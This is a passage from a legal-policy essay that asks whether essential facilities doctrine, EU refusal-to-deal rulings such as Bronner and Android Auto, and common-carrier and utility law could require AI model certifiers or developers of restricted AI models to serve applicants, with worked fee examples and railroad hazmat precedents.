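The Court also distinguished *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas stopped offering a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price, which suggested that it was giving up income to weaken a competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never voluntarily sold the network services at issue to anyone. A plaintiff therefore has a better chance if the monopolist used to deal with it or still sells the same thing to others.

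### Should courts revive the doctrine?

The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda complained in 1990 that the doctrine was "less a doctrine than an epithet". He accepted that a monopolist might occasionally have to deal with a rival, but thought no court should impose a duty that it could not explain and supervise. Herbert Hovenkamp, who continued Areeda's treatise on antitrust law, has argued for abandoning the doctrine and leaving compulsory sales to legislatures. *Competition And Monopoly*, which the U.S. Department of Justice published in 2008 and withdrew in 2009, took a similar view and added that judging whether sharing is feasible may require a court to decide how it would affect a facility's safe operation.

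Judges are poor at regulating prices, as critics of the doctrine say, but they don't always have to set a price from scratch. Some witnesses at the hearings behind the report suggested using the terms the monopolist already gives other customers. This works for a verifier with several clients or a developer with several hundred approved users, but it would not work for a model that nobody outside the company has ever used.

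Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller argued for reviving the doctrine in *Revitalizing Essential Facilities* (2008). They stressed that many people can use infrastructure such as a road or network at once, for purposes its owner cannot foresee, and that much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the owner. An owner that considers only its revenue will therefore grant too little access. Their argument applies well to a general-purpose AI model, except that users compete for computing power and some unforeseen purposes may be attacks. Nikolas Guggenberger's *Essential Platforms* (2021) would apply the doctrine to dominant digital platforms, requiring them to offer competitors access on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

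Erik Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, thinks both camps wrongly treat all refusals alike. A company might spend heavily on satellites and be the only one providing fast internet in rural areas. Its refusal would be "primary" if it didn't let another internet provider use the satellites, and "secondary" if it blocked other companies' internet telephone services so that its subscribers had to buy its own. Forcing it to help another internet provider would reduce the profit that justified building the satellites, while forcing it to carry rival telephone services would leave its internet monopoly intact.

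Erik Hovenkamp would leave primary refusals alone unless another body of law, such as patent law or regulation, indicated that the company should share. He would have courts judge secondary refusals much as they judge tying, where a seller makes customers who want one product take another as well. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market. This seems a better rule than near-total immunity, although the two markets are not always easy to separate. Denying the satellite company telephone profits could also reduce its incentive to launch satellites, though by a smaller amount.

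### From Bronner to Android Auto

The European rule comes from a dispute over newspaper delivery. Mediaprint, which had nearly half of Austria's daily newspaper circulation, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. It refused to deliver *Der Standard*, whose share was under 4%. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice said such a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, had no objective justification, and concerned a service indispensable to that company's business.

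*Der Standard* could use the post, shops and kiosks instead of Mediaprint's delivery service. Its publisher would also have had to show that a second delivery service was uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's, not just that a small newspaper could not afford its own. Ashurst, a law firm, explains that this strict condition protects a dominant company's property, its freedom of contract and its incentive to invest.

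The Court limited the condition in *Android Auto* (2025). Google's Android Auto shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Enel, an Italian energy company, launched an app in 2018 for finding and reserving charging points, and asked Google to make it compatible. Google replied that only media and messaging apps qualified, because it had no template for other kinds. It later cited security and the resources needed to make a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

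The Court held that Android Auto didn't have to be indispensable for a refusal of access to be an abuse. It was hard to call indispensable, since drivers could still use Enel's app on their phones. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), refusing access can be an abuse if a dominant company developed its platform with a view to use by others and the platform makes the applicant's app more attractive. The company had already accepted the cost of building a platform for others to use. Clifford Chance's *EU court rules Android Auto must ensure app interoperability* (2025) quotes the judgment as saying that another user would "not fundamentally alter the economic model" behind the investment.

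Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* describes this as the end of the essential facilities doctrine for digital platforms. That slightly overstates the change, because indispensability still matters for a platform that a dominant company owns and built solely for its own business. *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (Castillo de la Torre, 2025), a personal assessment by a director in the European Commission's legal service, describes *Bronner* as an exception that some lawyers had mistaken for the general rule.

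A dominant platform can refuse to develop a new template if the template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible to make. Otherwise it must develop the template within a reasonable time, and it can ask for a fair and proportionate payment. A shortage of engineers may therefore justify some delay, but not a permanent refusal. Castillo de la Torre notes that failing to answer a request can be evidence that the company had no justification. An applicant needs solid evidence that the refusal was capable of harming competition, but does not have to show that it drove anyone out.

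Enel's app was seven years old by October 2025, when Italy's highest administrative court largely upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *Italy*.

### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

The European Commission has since acted much faster in a dispute about AI. AI companies had used WhatsApp's interface for businesses to let people chat with their assistants. In October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced that it would exclude general-purpose assistants, and from 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. Meta readmitted the others in March for a fee, but Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

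On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the October policy. Such an order requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission provisionally found that Meta was dominant in consumer messaging and had closed an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". This wording follows *Android Auto*. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a Wolters Kluwer post, had already argued that Meta's terms were a refusal to deal under that judgment.

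Meta said the EU order to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots was regulatory overreach that let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The complaint is fair when applied to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was among the excluded assistants, but less fair when applied to a start-up. The final decision could still allow a reasonable fee, since the *Android Auto* ruling allows one.

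The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta had appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. No ruling on the appeal has been reported, and an appeal does not by itself suspend an order. The measures last until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

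The order came less than five months after the ban took effect, soon enough to matter even for a product with a commercial life of a year. But Ribera stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing. If an applicant has never had access to a restricted AI model, a regulator has no earlier terms to restore. A mistaken order to supply a hacking model could also do damage that no later judgment would undo, whereas Meta will have lost some fees if the Commission turns out to be wrong about WhatsApp.

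### A sole verifier under the MCI test

Suppose only one company holds a verifier's licence under the FRONTIER Act, and it refuses to work for a very large developer that is legally required to hire a verifier. The developer sues, using the MCI test.

The developer can easily prove that the gatekeeper has a monopoly, because no other company can lawfully do its work. The licence makes the monopoly legitimate, but a lawful monopolist can still break the law by excluding rivals.

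A developer can't duplicate the facility by setting up its own verifier, because the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It could encourage another company to apply for a licence, but that company might not get one before the developer's deadline.

An outright refusal is clearly a denial of access. An offer to start in nine months, or to do the work for twice what another client pays, would be harder to classify. An unfavourable report is not a denial, because the developer has had its assessment. The doctrine could at most give the developer a right to have the report reviewed.

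Safety would be a poor excuse for refusing a safety assessment, but the assessment might not be feasible if the verifier had no staff free. A court could check that by looking at the verifier's other contracts, which would also show what terms were normal.

A developer's essential facilities claim against an independent verifier fails because the doctrine protects competitors, and the verifier does not compete with the developers it assesses. Refusing to assess one of them doesn't help the verifier keep or extend its monopoly. The verifier may be acting out of spite, laziness or political pressure, and the developer may be fined for having no verifier, but monopoly law isn't meant to address those motives or that harm.

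The answer would change if several large developers owned the verifier, as the railroads owned the St. Louis crossing. A court could then issue an order like the one in *Associated Press*, forbidding the owners to consider whether an applicant competes with them. But the FRONTIER Act's independence requirement should prevent such ownership. This removes the verifier's most obvious motive for excluding a developer, but it also leaves an excluded developer without its best antitrust claim.

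A company that wanted to become a second verifier would compete with the first, and might ask for its test questions. In Erik Hovenkamp's terms, denying that request would be a primary refusal, and a court would probably protect the first verifier's investment in writing the questions. The licence would be a more serious obstacle for the applicant, and only the under secretary of commerce can grant it.

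Under *Trinko*, a court would probably leave the matter to the Commerce Department if Congress required verifiers to accept clients and empowered the department to enforce that duty. The July text contains no such duty, so this reason for staying out would be weaker. But judges who agree with Richard Posner, a prominent judge and antitrust scholar, would object that a court should not supply the regulation that Congress left out.

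European law offers the developer another route, because it also prohibits a dominant company from charging unfair prices or treating similar customers differently. The carmaker British Leyland controlled the certificates needed to register its cars in the United Kingdom. It refused them for some left-hand-drive cars that traders were bringing back from the continent, and charged far more for others than for right-hand-drive cars. The Court of Justice upheld a finding of abuse in 1986. British Leyland had a commercial interest in stopping cheap imports, so the case is not a perfect match for an independent verifier. The Court's reasoning on fees should still help a client charged several times the normal price for the same check.

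### A restricted AI model under the MCI test

Now suppose a developer refuses to give a small security firm access to its restricted hacking model, and the firm's code scanner competes with one the developer sells. Unlike the developer in the previous example, the firm could show that the two sides compete, but it would struggle to meet most of the test's other requirements.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply vetted defenders with powerful models, so none of them obviously has a monopoly. If all three independently reject the firm, it has no access to any such model but still has no monopolist to sue. Anthropic may briefly have had no equal when it launched Mythos Preview, but courts look for lasting market power.

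**Duplication.** The firm could not afford to train a frontier model, but it could build on an open one. Zapata Sevilla argues in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that open models may reduce the need for access to large technology companies' models. An open model somewhat less skilled than Mythos might be adequate for routine checks, but a bank choosing between two scanners would want the one that misses fewer flaws.

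Open models will probably catch up within months, so the model the firm was refused may no longer be special by the time of a trial. The firm could reply that the facility is the developer's best model at any given time. This describes the firm's disadvantage better, but the court would have to order access to models that do not exist yet and whose dangers nobody has tested.

The doctrine requires that access was denied to a competitor. The security firm meets this requirement because it competes with the developer's scanner. A hospital that wants to check its own systems would not meet it, although it may need the model more. The doctrine would therefore help the developer's business rivals before the people restricted-access programmes are supposed to protect.

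Under Erik Hovenkamp's distinction, refusing the security firm is a secondary refusal, because the developer would keep its position in AI models if it had to supply the firm. A company that wants Fable 5's help to build a competing frontier model faces a primary refusal, because compelling that help would directly reduce the return on Fable 5. His proposal would therefore give the security firm a better chance of access than current law does, but the rival AI developer would have almost no chance.

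**Feasibility.** The firm must prove that the developer could supply it safely. Its best evidence would be that the developer already supplies other companies. If OpenAI lets 16 partners build its restricted models into their products, it could plainly supply a seventeenth whose security is equally good. The comparison would fail if the firm had weaker account controls, or if its product let anonymous customers prompt the model. A shortage of computing power might justify a queue, provided that the developer's favored partners also had to wait.

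A court that considers only one applicant can still underestimate the risk. Suppose every approved organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of letting an attacker use the model, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 2%. With 20,000, it is about 86%. Adding the security firm barely changes either figure, so excluding it looks unreasonable, but thousands of others could make the same argument. The developer may need to limit the number of approved organisations, but it can't use that limit to justify choosing them by whether they compete with it.

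*Aspen Skiing* would give the firm a better claim if the developer had supplied it for a year and then cut it off without a good reason. But a developer that fears a lawsuit whenever it withdraws access may hesitate to close a suspicious account, or may admit fewer applicants. The U.S. Department of Justice worried about the second effect and concluded that past dealing should generally carry little weight.

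### The same refusal under European law

If the developer were dominant in Europe, the firm could rely on the *Android Auto* judgment. A company that builds a model to sell to other businesses has developed it with their use in mind, so the firm would not have to show that the model was indispensable. It would only have to show that the model made the firm's scanner more attractive and that the refusal could harm competition between scanners. A slightly weaker open model would then matter much less.

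A model built only for the developer's own staff would probably still fall under *Bronner*. The security firm would have to show that it could not do business without the model, and that even a company as large as the developer could not economically build another. That seems nearly impossible when several companies are training frontier models. European law therefore gives a dominant developer some reason to keep its best models to itself. Castillo de la Torre thinks critics exaggerate such consequences, because the Court looked at the purpose for which the company developed the platform. On that reading, *Android Auto* could still apply to a developer that built a model for sale and later withheld it.

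Before that judgment, Zapata Sevilla favoured a strict standard for compulsory access so that large companies would keep investing in general-purpose models. Vipra and Korinek found that such models tend towards natural monopoly at the frontier. This tendency can support either side, because it makes a lasting monopoly more likely but also makes the return on the first company's investment more important.

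*Android Auto* speaks of threats to the platform itself, such as an app that could make the car's screen fail. A hacking model mainly endangers other people's computers, which makes the safety defence less straightforward. A court could well accept that danger as an objective justification, but an older case suggests that it would look closely at who made the decision. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails and said those nails were unsafe. In 1991 a European court ruled that it is not a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous. Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had not asked those authorities to act.

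An AI developer can argue that its position is different, because it controls the use of its own product and often has no public authority to turn to. That argument will weaken as governments begin to decide who may have such models. A developer that refuses access on safety grounds would also do well to give reasons, because under *Android Auto* silence can count against a dominant company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to explain a rejection.

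### Why the doctrine does not reach a government reviewer

A federal office that reviews every new model controls a narrower chokepoint than any private verifier, but a developer can't use the MCI test against it. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of trying to monopolise their production. The Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was part of the federal government and so outside the Sherman Act. If the Act does not cover a government body that sells stamps and delivers parcels, it certainly does not cover one that tests AI models for national security.

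The doctrine would fit badly even without that rule. A reviewer has no product that competes with the developer's. If an official delays a model to help a political ally, the ally gets the commercial benefit. A judge would also have no normal price or contract to use as a benchmark.

EU competition law applies to anyone engaged in economic activity, so what a body does matters more than who owns it. In 1997 the Court of Justice ruled that a private company was performing a public task outside competition law when it monitored pollution in Genoa's oil port and charged ships for it, whether or not they wanted the service. In 2013 the Court ruled that competition law did apply to Italian companies that certified building contractors, because they competed for clients and worked for profit.

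Most notified bodies resemble the Italian certifiers. A verifier would look more like the pollution watcher in Genoa if officials assigned it to developers at random and paid it from a compulsory levy. The audits in Gujarat suggest that such a scheme could make verifiers more honest. But developers might then be unable to use competition law against verifiers, and the scheme would need its own rules on delay and equal treatment.

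## Common carriage and utility regulation

Monopoly law does little for a developer turned away by an independent verifier, because the two don't compete. The older law of common carriers applies whether or not the parties compete. A railway must accept a farmer's grain even if it has no stake in the grain trade, and the farmer doesn't have to show that a refusal would harm a market. Legislatures later placed similar duties on pipelines, telephone companies and power companies, and several writers now want to extend them to AI.

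### What a carrier owes its customers

A carrier must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, and it can violate this duty without explicitly refusing. In *Pejepscot Industrial Park* (2003), the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railroads, found that a group of railroads had done so by failing to quote a price to a shipper that asked for one. A certifier's service would be its review, so leaving an application unanswered would be a similar failure.

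A carrier could evade its duty to serve by charging more than customers can afford. Its rates must therefore be just and reasonable, which allows it to earn a profit but not to charge whatever a desperate customer would pay.

A carrier must also avoid undue discrimination, which means treating customers differently without a good reason. It can charge more for a longer or riskier journey, but its owner's shares in one mill don't justify charging another mill more for the same journey.

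Customers can't detect discrimination if they don't know what others pay, so carriers traditionally had to publish their terms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes how regulated firms filed price lists, called tariffs, and had to charge everyone the listed price.

Finally, a carrier can't withdraw service without cause. When an Arkansas railroad stopped serving a branch line, the regulator rejected a complaint from four shippers, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 1998. A railroad needs the regulator's approval to abandon a line permanently. That approval also protects the railroad, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that customers could not sue under state law over a withdrawal that the federal regulator had found reasonable.

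### Dangerous cargo

At common law, carriers could refuse goods outside their usual trade, goods they had no room for, and goods they had reason to think dangerous. In 1866 a leaking crate of nitroglycerine exploded at the San Francisco office of Wells Fargo, an express company. In the resulting case, the Supreme Court said that a carrier could demand to know what was in a package, and refuse it if the owner wouldn't say, only when the package or the circumstances gave good ground for suspicion.

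American railroads lost much of this discretion once federal agencies began to write detailed safety rules. In the 1970s, 22 eastern railroads would carry spent nuclear fuel and reactor waste only under private contracts, which typically let them stop service at will and limited their liability. They argued that their own "lamentably poor" safety records made them unfit to carry the material as ordinary freight.

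In *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1979), the Sixth Circuit upheld an order requiring railroads to publish rates for cargo they did not want to carry. A railroad could not refuse cargo as too dangerous if it met federal safety standards. It had to take that argument to the agencies that wrote the standards, and the court remarked that none of these railroads had ever sent those agencies a comment. A railroad could, however, ask the rail regulator to approve stricter precautions for its own trains if it could show they were reasonable.

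The railroads then published rates that required a special train for each shipment. The special trains cost several times as much as regular service, and the regulator found no real safety benefit, mainly because the fuel already travelled in heavily shielded casks weighing about 300,000 pounds. In *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit let the regulator cancel the rates. It held that a precaution's safety benefit must be proportionate to its cost, and that the precaution must be an economical way of getting that benefit. A court will presume that expensive extra precautions are unnecessary where expert agencies have already written complete standards.

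Union Pacific tried again with chlorine, which is toxic to inhale. It declined to quote rates for journeys averaging 1,900 miles through several large cities (Surface Transportation Board, 2009), arguing that its customers' buyers could get chlorine from closer suppliers. The Department of Transportation replied that only Congress could change a carrier's duty (Transport Topics, *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat*). The Surface Transportation Board ruled that Union Pacific had to quote rates and provide the service (Bulk Transporter, *NACD hails ruling affirming railroad's hazmat obligation*, 2009).

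A carrier that can't refuse dangerous cargo has to bear risks it would rather avoid. The railroads' trade association complains in *Common Carrier Obligation* (AAR, 2023) that no insurer will fully cover the worst accidents and that regulated rates don't reflect the full cost, so shippers have too little reason to switch to safer chemicals. Union Pacific responded by making shippers of toxic cargo cover every liability that was not its own fault, under terms described in the Surface Transportation Board's *Union Pacific Railroad Company—Petition for Declaratory Order* (2011). The Board declined to approve those terms in 2013, finding them too broad and poorly supported. The American Chemistry Council (2023), which represents shippers, says railroads use their market power to pass on risks that the railroads are best able to reduce.

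The modern railroad cases work because someone other than the railroad decides what is safe enough to carry. No US agency seems to have published a standard for who may safely use a hacking model, so an AI developer judges each applicant for itself, much as Wells Fargo judged each package. If a government set a standard, it could forbid developers to refuse applicants who met it, but let developers seek approval for stricter conditions. It would also have to decide who pays when an approved user does damage.

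### From grain elevators to utilities

In the 1870s, most grain travelling from the Midwest to the east passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the 14 elevators that stored it and agreed on prices. Illinois capped those prices. Two of the owners, Ira Munn and George Scott, argued that the state was taking their property. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the cap, because the elevators stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed. The Court held that private property used this way was "affected with a public interest", so the public could regulate it. Justice Field objected in dissent that the public has an interest in almost every business, so the principle had no obvious limit.

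States could not regulate railway journeys that crossed their borders, and in 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act to do so. The Act required reasonable rates, banned undue preferences, made railroads publish their prices, and created a commission to hear complaints. The commission had no clear power to set rates until the Hepburn Act of 1906, which also made interstate oil pipelines common carriers, as FERC's *Interstate Commerce Act* (2020) records. Congress reused much of the 1887 Act's language to regulate telephones in 1934 and wholesale electricity in 1935.

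The courts eventually stopped trying to define which businesses are affected with a public interest. When the Supreme Court upheld a minimum price for milk in 1934, it said there was no closed class of businesses whose prices a state could regulate. A legislature could therefore treat an AI certifier as a utility if it had a reasonable purpose for doing so. The main constitutional limit on the price is that it can't be too low to give the owner a fair return.

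### Monopoly, public offer or public importance

Lawyers disagree about why carriers have these duties, and each reason would cover different AI gatekeepers.

One reason is monopoly, which describes a sole verifier as well as it did the Chicago elevators, but describes AI developers less well. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent in 2025 on access to models through APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model. OpenAI received 27%, down from half two years earlier, and Google received 21%. Ramzanali and Rajan fear a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader exploits its customers for a few months before the next one overtakes it. That would justify a ban on discrimination more easily than price controls, since a regulator might still be working out the right price when another company took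 the lead.

Another traditional reason for a duty to serve is that the business has offered its services to the public. An innkeeper who hangs out a sign can't turn away a traveller while rooms are free. On this view, a certifier that advertises for clients has a duty to take them, and so does a developer that sells a model to anyone with a credit card. A developer that supplies only a vetted list of customers, or keeps its model to itself, has made no such offer. The rule would therefore bind the more open companies and give the others a reason to stay closed.

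The railroads that carried nuclear waste relied on this reasoning, saying they had never offered to carry it for the public, only for particular customers by contract. The Sixth Circuit accepted that common carrier status may once have depended on a public offer, but held that the 1887 Act had created a broader duty and that "public needs must shape the boundaries" of that duty. The country needed to move the waste, and trucks would have exposed more people to radiation.

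The argument from public importance could apply to both certifiers and developers. Vipra and Korinek argue that anyone without access to leading AI models may be at a great economic disadvantage, which they compare to lacking electricity. But Justice Field's objection applies here. Bread is important too, and nobody regulates bakers as common carriers, because customers can go to another bakery.

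The argument for common carrier status is simpler for a certifier whose reviews are mandatory than for any developer. If the state requires a company to buy a review, it should also require someone to sell the company one. This holds even when there are several certifiers, since all of them might refuse the same unpopular client.

### An invented tariff for a sole certifier

A certifier that must accept every client could still exclude some of them through its fees, so a regulator would probably have to approve those too. American rail law told the regulator to allow enough revenue to cover operating costs "under honest, economical, and efficient management", plus a reasonable profit on capital. As a formula,

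*R* = *C* + *rK*,

where *R* is the revenue the company may collect, *C* its operating cost, *K* the capital it has invested and *r* the allowed rate of return.

Suppose one certifier reviews every frontier model. It spends $30 million a year on staff and other running costs, and has $20 million invested in equipment. A 10% return on that investment is $2 million, so it may collect $32 million. If it carries out 40 reviews a year, each costs $0.8 million. The regulator could instead charge by size:

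| | 30 small firms | 10 large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $0.8m each, $24m in all | $0.8m each, $8m in all | $32m |
| Tiered fee | $0.2m each, $6m in all | $2.6m each, $26m in all | $32m |

Under the tiered fee, a small firm pays $200,000, a tenth of the $2 million that took a third of its profit in the earlier example. Whether the fee counts as undue discrimination depends partly on what the reviews cost. If a small firm's review costs $600,000, a large firm's must cost $1.4 million on average, and each large firm is paying an extra $1.2 million to subsidize the small firms. Utilities have often had such subsidies, but they are hard to sustain with more than one seller. A second certifier could charge large firms $2 million each and win all of them, leaving the first with 30 small clients who each pay a third of what their review costs. A levy on large firms, payable whichever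 certifier they used, would avoid this.

To set either fee, the regulator must know which of the certifier's costs are necessary. This is hard to judge when the certifier says an expensive procedure makes people safer, as the dispute over special trains shows. The regulator must also value the equipment. If the certifier persuades the regulator that the equipment is worth $40 million instead of $20 million, the flat fee rises to $0.85 million.

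Setting the tiered fee also requires a forecast of demand. If two large firms stop building models, the certifier loses $5.2 million in revenue under the tiered fee, more than twice its allowed profit, though it also saves the cost of two reviews. Under the flat fee, it would lose only $1.6 million.

Regulators often check a price against similar ones elsewhere, but a sole certifier has no comparable prices. The Surface Transportation Board faced this problem with chlorine shipping rates in 2010, when neither the shipper nor Union Pacific could offer good comparisons because there were so few similar shipments. The Board capped the rates on two routes at 356% and 346% of variable cost (the part of the cost that changes with traffic) and ordered railroads to report more data. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a monopolist could set its own prices subject to approval. The regulator would then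 not have to design a tariff, but it would still need most of the same information to judge one.

### Proposals to apply these duties to AI

Existing proposals mostly concern access to AI models, not to certifiers. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider equal-access rules for chips, cloud computing and data as well as for models. They don't want to rely on antitrust courts, which act case by case and often after a market has become concentrated. But they regard neutrality rules as second best where a supplier competes with its customers. The regulator has to notice unequal treatment or wait for a complaint, and a company may be afraid to complain about a supplier it can't do without.

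They generally prefer structural separation, which bans a company from a line of business. The Hepburn Act, for example, stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A regulator can see fairly easily whether a railroad owns a coal mine, but not whether it has delayed a rival's coal. Separation doesn't replace the carrier's other duties, because a railroad that owns no mines can still overcharge the mines it serves.

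Vipra and Korinek would go as far as regulating the leading models as utilities if those models become important enough. Besides equal access and reasonable prices, they want reliability standards, since a business that has built its product around one model may be unable to switch quickly. They also suggest requiring developers to invest in safety research in proportion to the risks, much as banks must hold capital against their own risks.

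Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up less than five days' notice that it was ending direct access to some models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing coding tool. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

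The draft copies the Communications Act's ban on unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and applies it to a developer's own products and companies the developer has invested in. The ban covers prices, speed and which versions of a model a customer can use. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could not use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with it, or favour their affiliates when computing power is scarce. They could still offer different levels of service at different prices.

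Ramzanali and Rajan say this would have protected Windsurf. It probably would have, although Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main rival was not in a similar position to other customers. The draft would also affect restricted models. A developer that put its best hacking model into its own code scanner a month before supplying it to rival scanners would need a good reason for the delay.

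The draft's safety exception needs more work. Ramzanali and Rajan want developers to be free to refuse customers who create fraud or security risks, but the exception says only that nothing in the draft requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses developers from taking precautions but doesn't permit them to refuse anyone. A court would probably understand the intent, but a cautious developer might not want to rely on that.

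Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* reports that El-Sayed, then a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, wanted to regulate AI companies as public utilities and eventually move to public ownership. Public ownership would remove a private owner's commercial motive for excluding rivals, but it would give officials direct control over who gets a model.

### Weak incentives and captured regulators

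The usual economic objection to basing prices on costs is that it gives a company little reason to cut costs. If the hypothetical certifier finds a way to save $5 million a year, the regulator will lower its fees by that amount at the next review. The certifier may even profit from waste. If it can borrow at 6% and the regulator allows it a 10% return on investment, buying $10 million of unneeded computers earns it an extra $0.4 million a year.

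Regulators can respond by fixing the fee for several years and letting the company keep what it saves, as Britain has done with several utilities. This works well when customers notice poor quality, as they do during a power cut. A certifier could save money most easily by shortening its tests, and nobody may notice until a certified model causes harm. Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure for lower prices can reduce quality in the same way. A fixed fee would therefore require independent rechecks of the certifier's work, like those in the Gujarat experiment, and paying for them would reduce the saving.

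Another objection is that regulators may come to serve the industry they regulate, which economists call capture. From 1935 a new American trucking company generally needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and existing carriers could object to its application. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. Congress then opened both industries to competition. A utility commission for AI could protect the largest developers in the same way and describe the protection as safety.

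Supporters can reply that the worst of this came from control over entry, which a neutrality rule doesn't require. A commission can set a certifier's fees without deciding how many certifiers there are. Published tariffs also make favouritism easier to see. And leaving AI without a regulator has not kept politics out of it, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. These are good arguments for a narrow duty but weaker ones for full utility regulation, because regulators who must guarantee a company a fair return have a reason to protect it from rivals that could make that return impossible.

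### Free speech and the end of net neutrality

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large social media companies remove or demote users' posts. Supporters defended the laws partly by arguing that these companies are common carriers. The companies replied that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech. Dickinson (2024), in *Beyond Social Media Analogues*, warned judges against settling the matter by comparing platforms to a parade or a shopping mall, since platforms do too many different things to resemble either. Later that year, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but said that a platform's selection and arrangement of posts for a main feed is expression.

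A duty to review models should raise less difficulty, because it governs whom a certifier must serve, not what it must conclude. A rule on who may buy access to an AI developer's model, and at what price, resembles the rules for telephone companies. But a rule requiring the model to answer every question, or forbidding it to favour one political view, would interfere with the developer's choices about the model's output and would be much easier to challenge.

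Whatever the courts decide about speech, a strict duty to serve all comers might make it unlawful for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon the uses that led to their dispute. A neutrality rule would probably allow the refusal if Anthropic refused the same uses to every customer.

The closest recent precedent is net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow particular websites or charge them for faster delivery. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules based on common carriage in 2015, repealed them two years later under a new president, and restored them in 2024. The Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025. The Communications Act allows the commission to impose a carrier's duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service", and the court decided that broadband was an information service. A Supreme Court ruling the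 year before had ended the requirement that judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

The decision is a warning to any agency that tries to make AI companies common carriers under an old law. Ramzanali and Rajan expect a neutrality rule from the Federal Trade Commission to be challenged in court, which is one reason they want Congress to act. The ruling doesn't stop Congress, because the court interpreted an existing statute and did not decide whether neutrality rules are constitutional or wise. States may also have some room to act, since California's net neutrality law survived a challenge in another appeals court.

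A new statute could run into the same problem if its definitions become outdated. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, observes that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted the 2015 rules, favours an expert agency that can adapt. But an agency can adapt only within the powers Congress gives it, which tempts drafters to define those powers broadly. Ramzanali and Rajan's definition of a foundation model covers AI software that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. Their draft has no minimum size, so a two-person company selling an email spam filter might have to publish its prices and defend every discount.

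## Interconnection disputes in which safety was the reason for refusal

A company with a duty to serve can still refuse a connection by saying it would be dangerous. American telephone companies gave this reason for decades when refusing interconnection, the joining of one firm's equipment or network to another's. The dispute over outside telephone equipment lasted nearly thirty years, and regulators eventually allowed the equipment. Later disputes over power lines, smartphones and web browsers raise the same problem, but with dangers that are larger or harder to measure.

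### The ban on outside devices

AT&T ran the long-distance network and served more than 80% of American telephones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all the equipment AT&T used. The terms AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred customers from attaching any device the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T could cut off anyone who did.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone and kept people nearby from overhearing the speaker. More than 125,000 went into use after 1921, but some distributors stopped selling it when telephone companies warned them that it broke the rules. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC sided with AT&T seven years later, four years after the final arguments.

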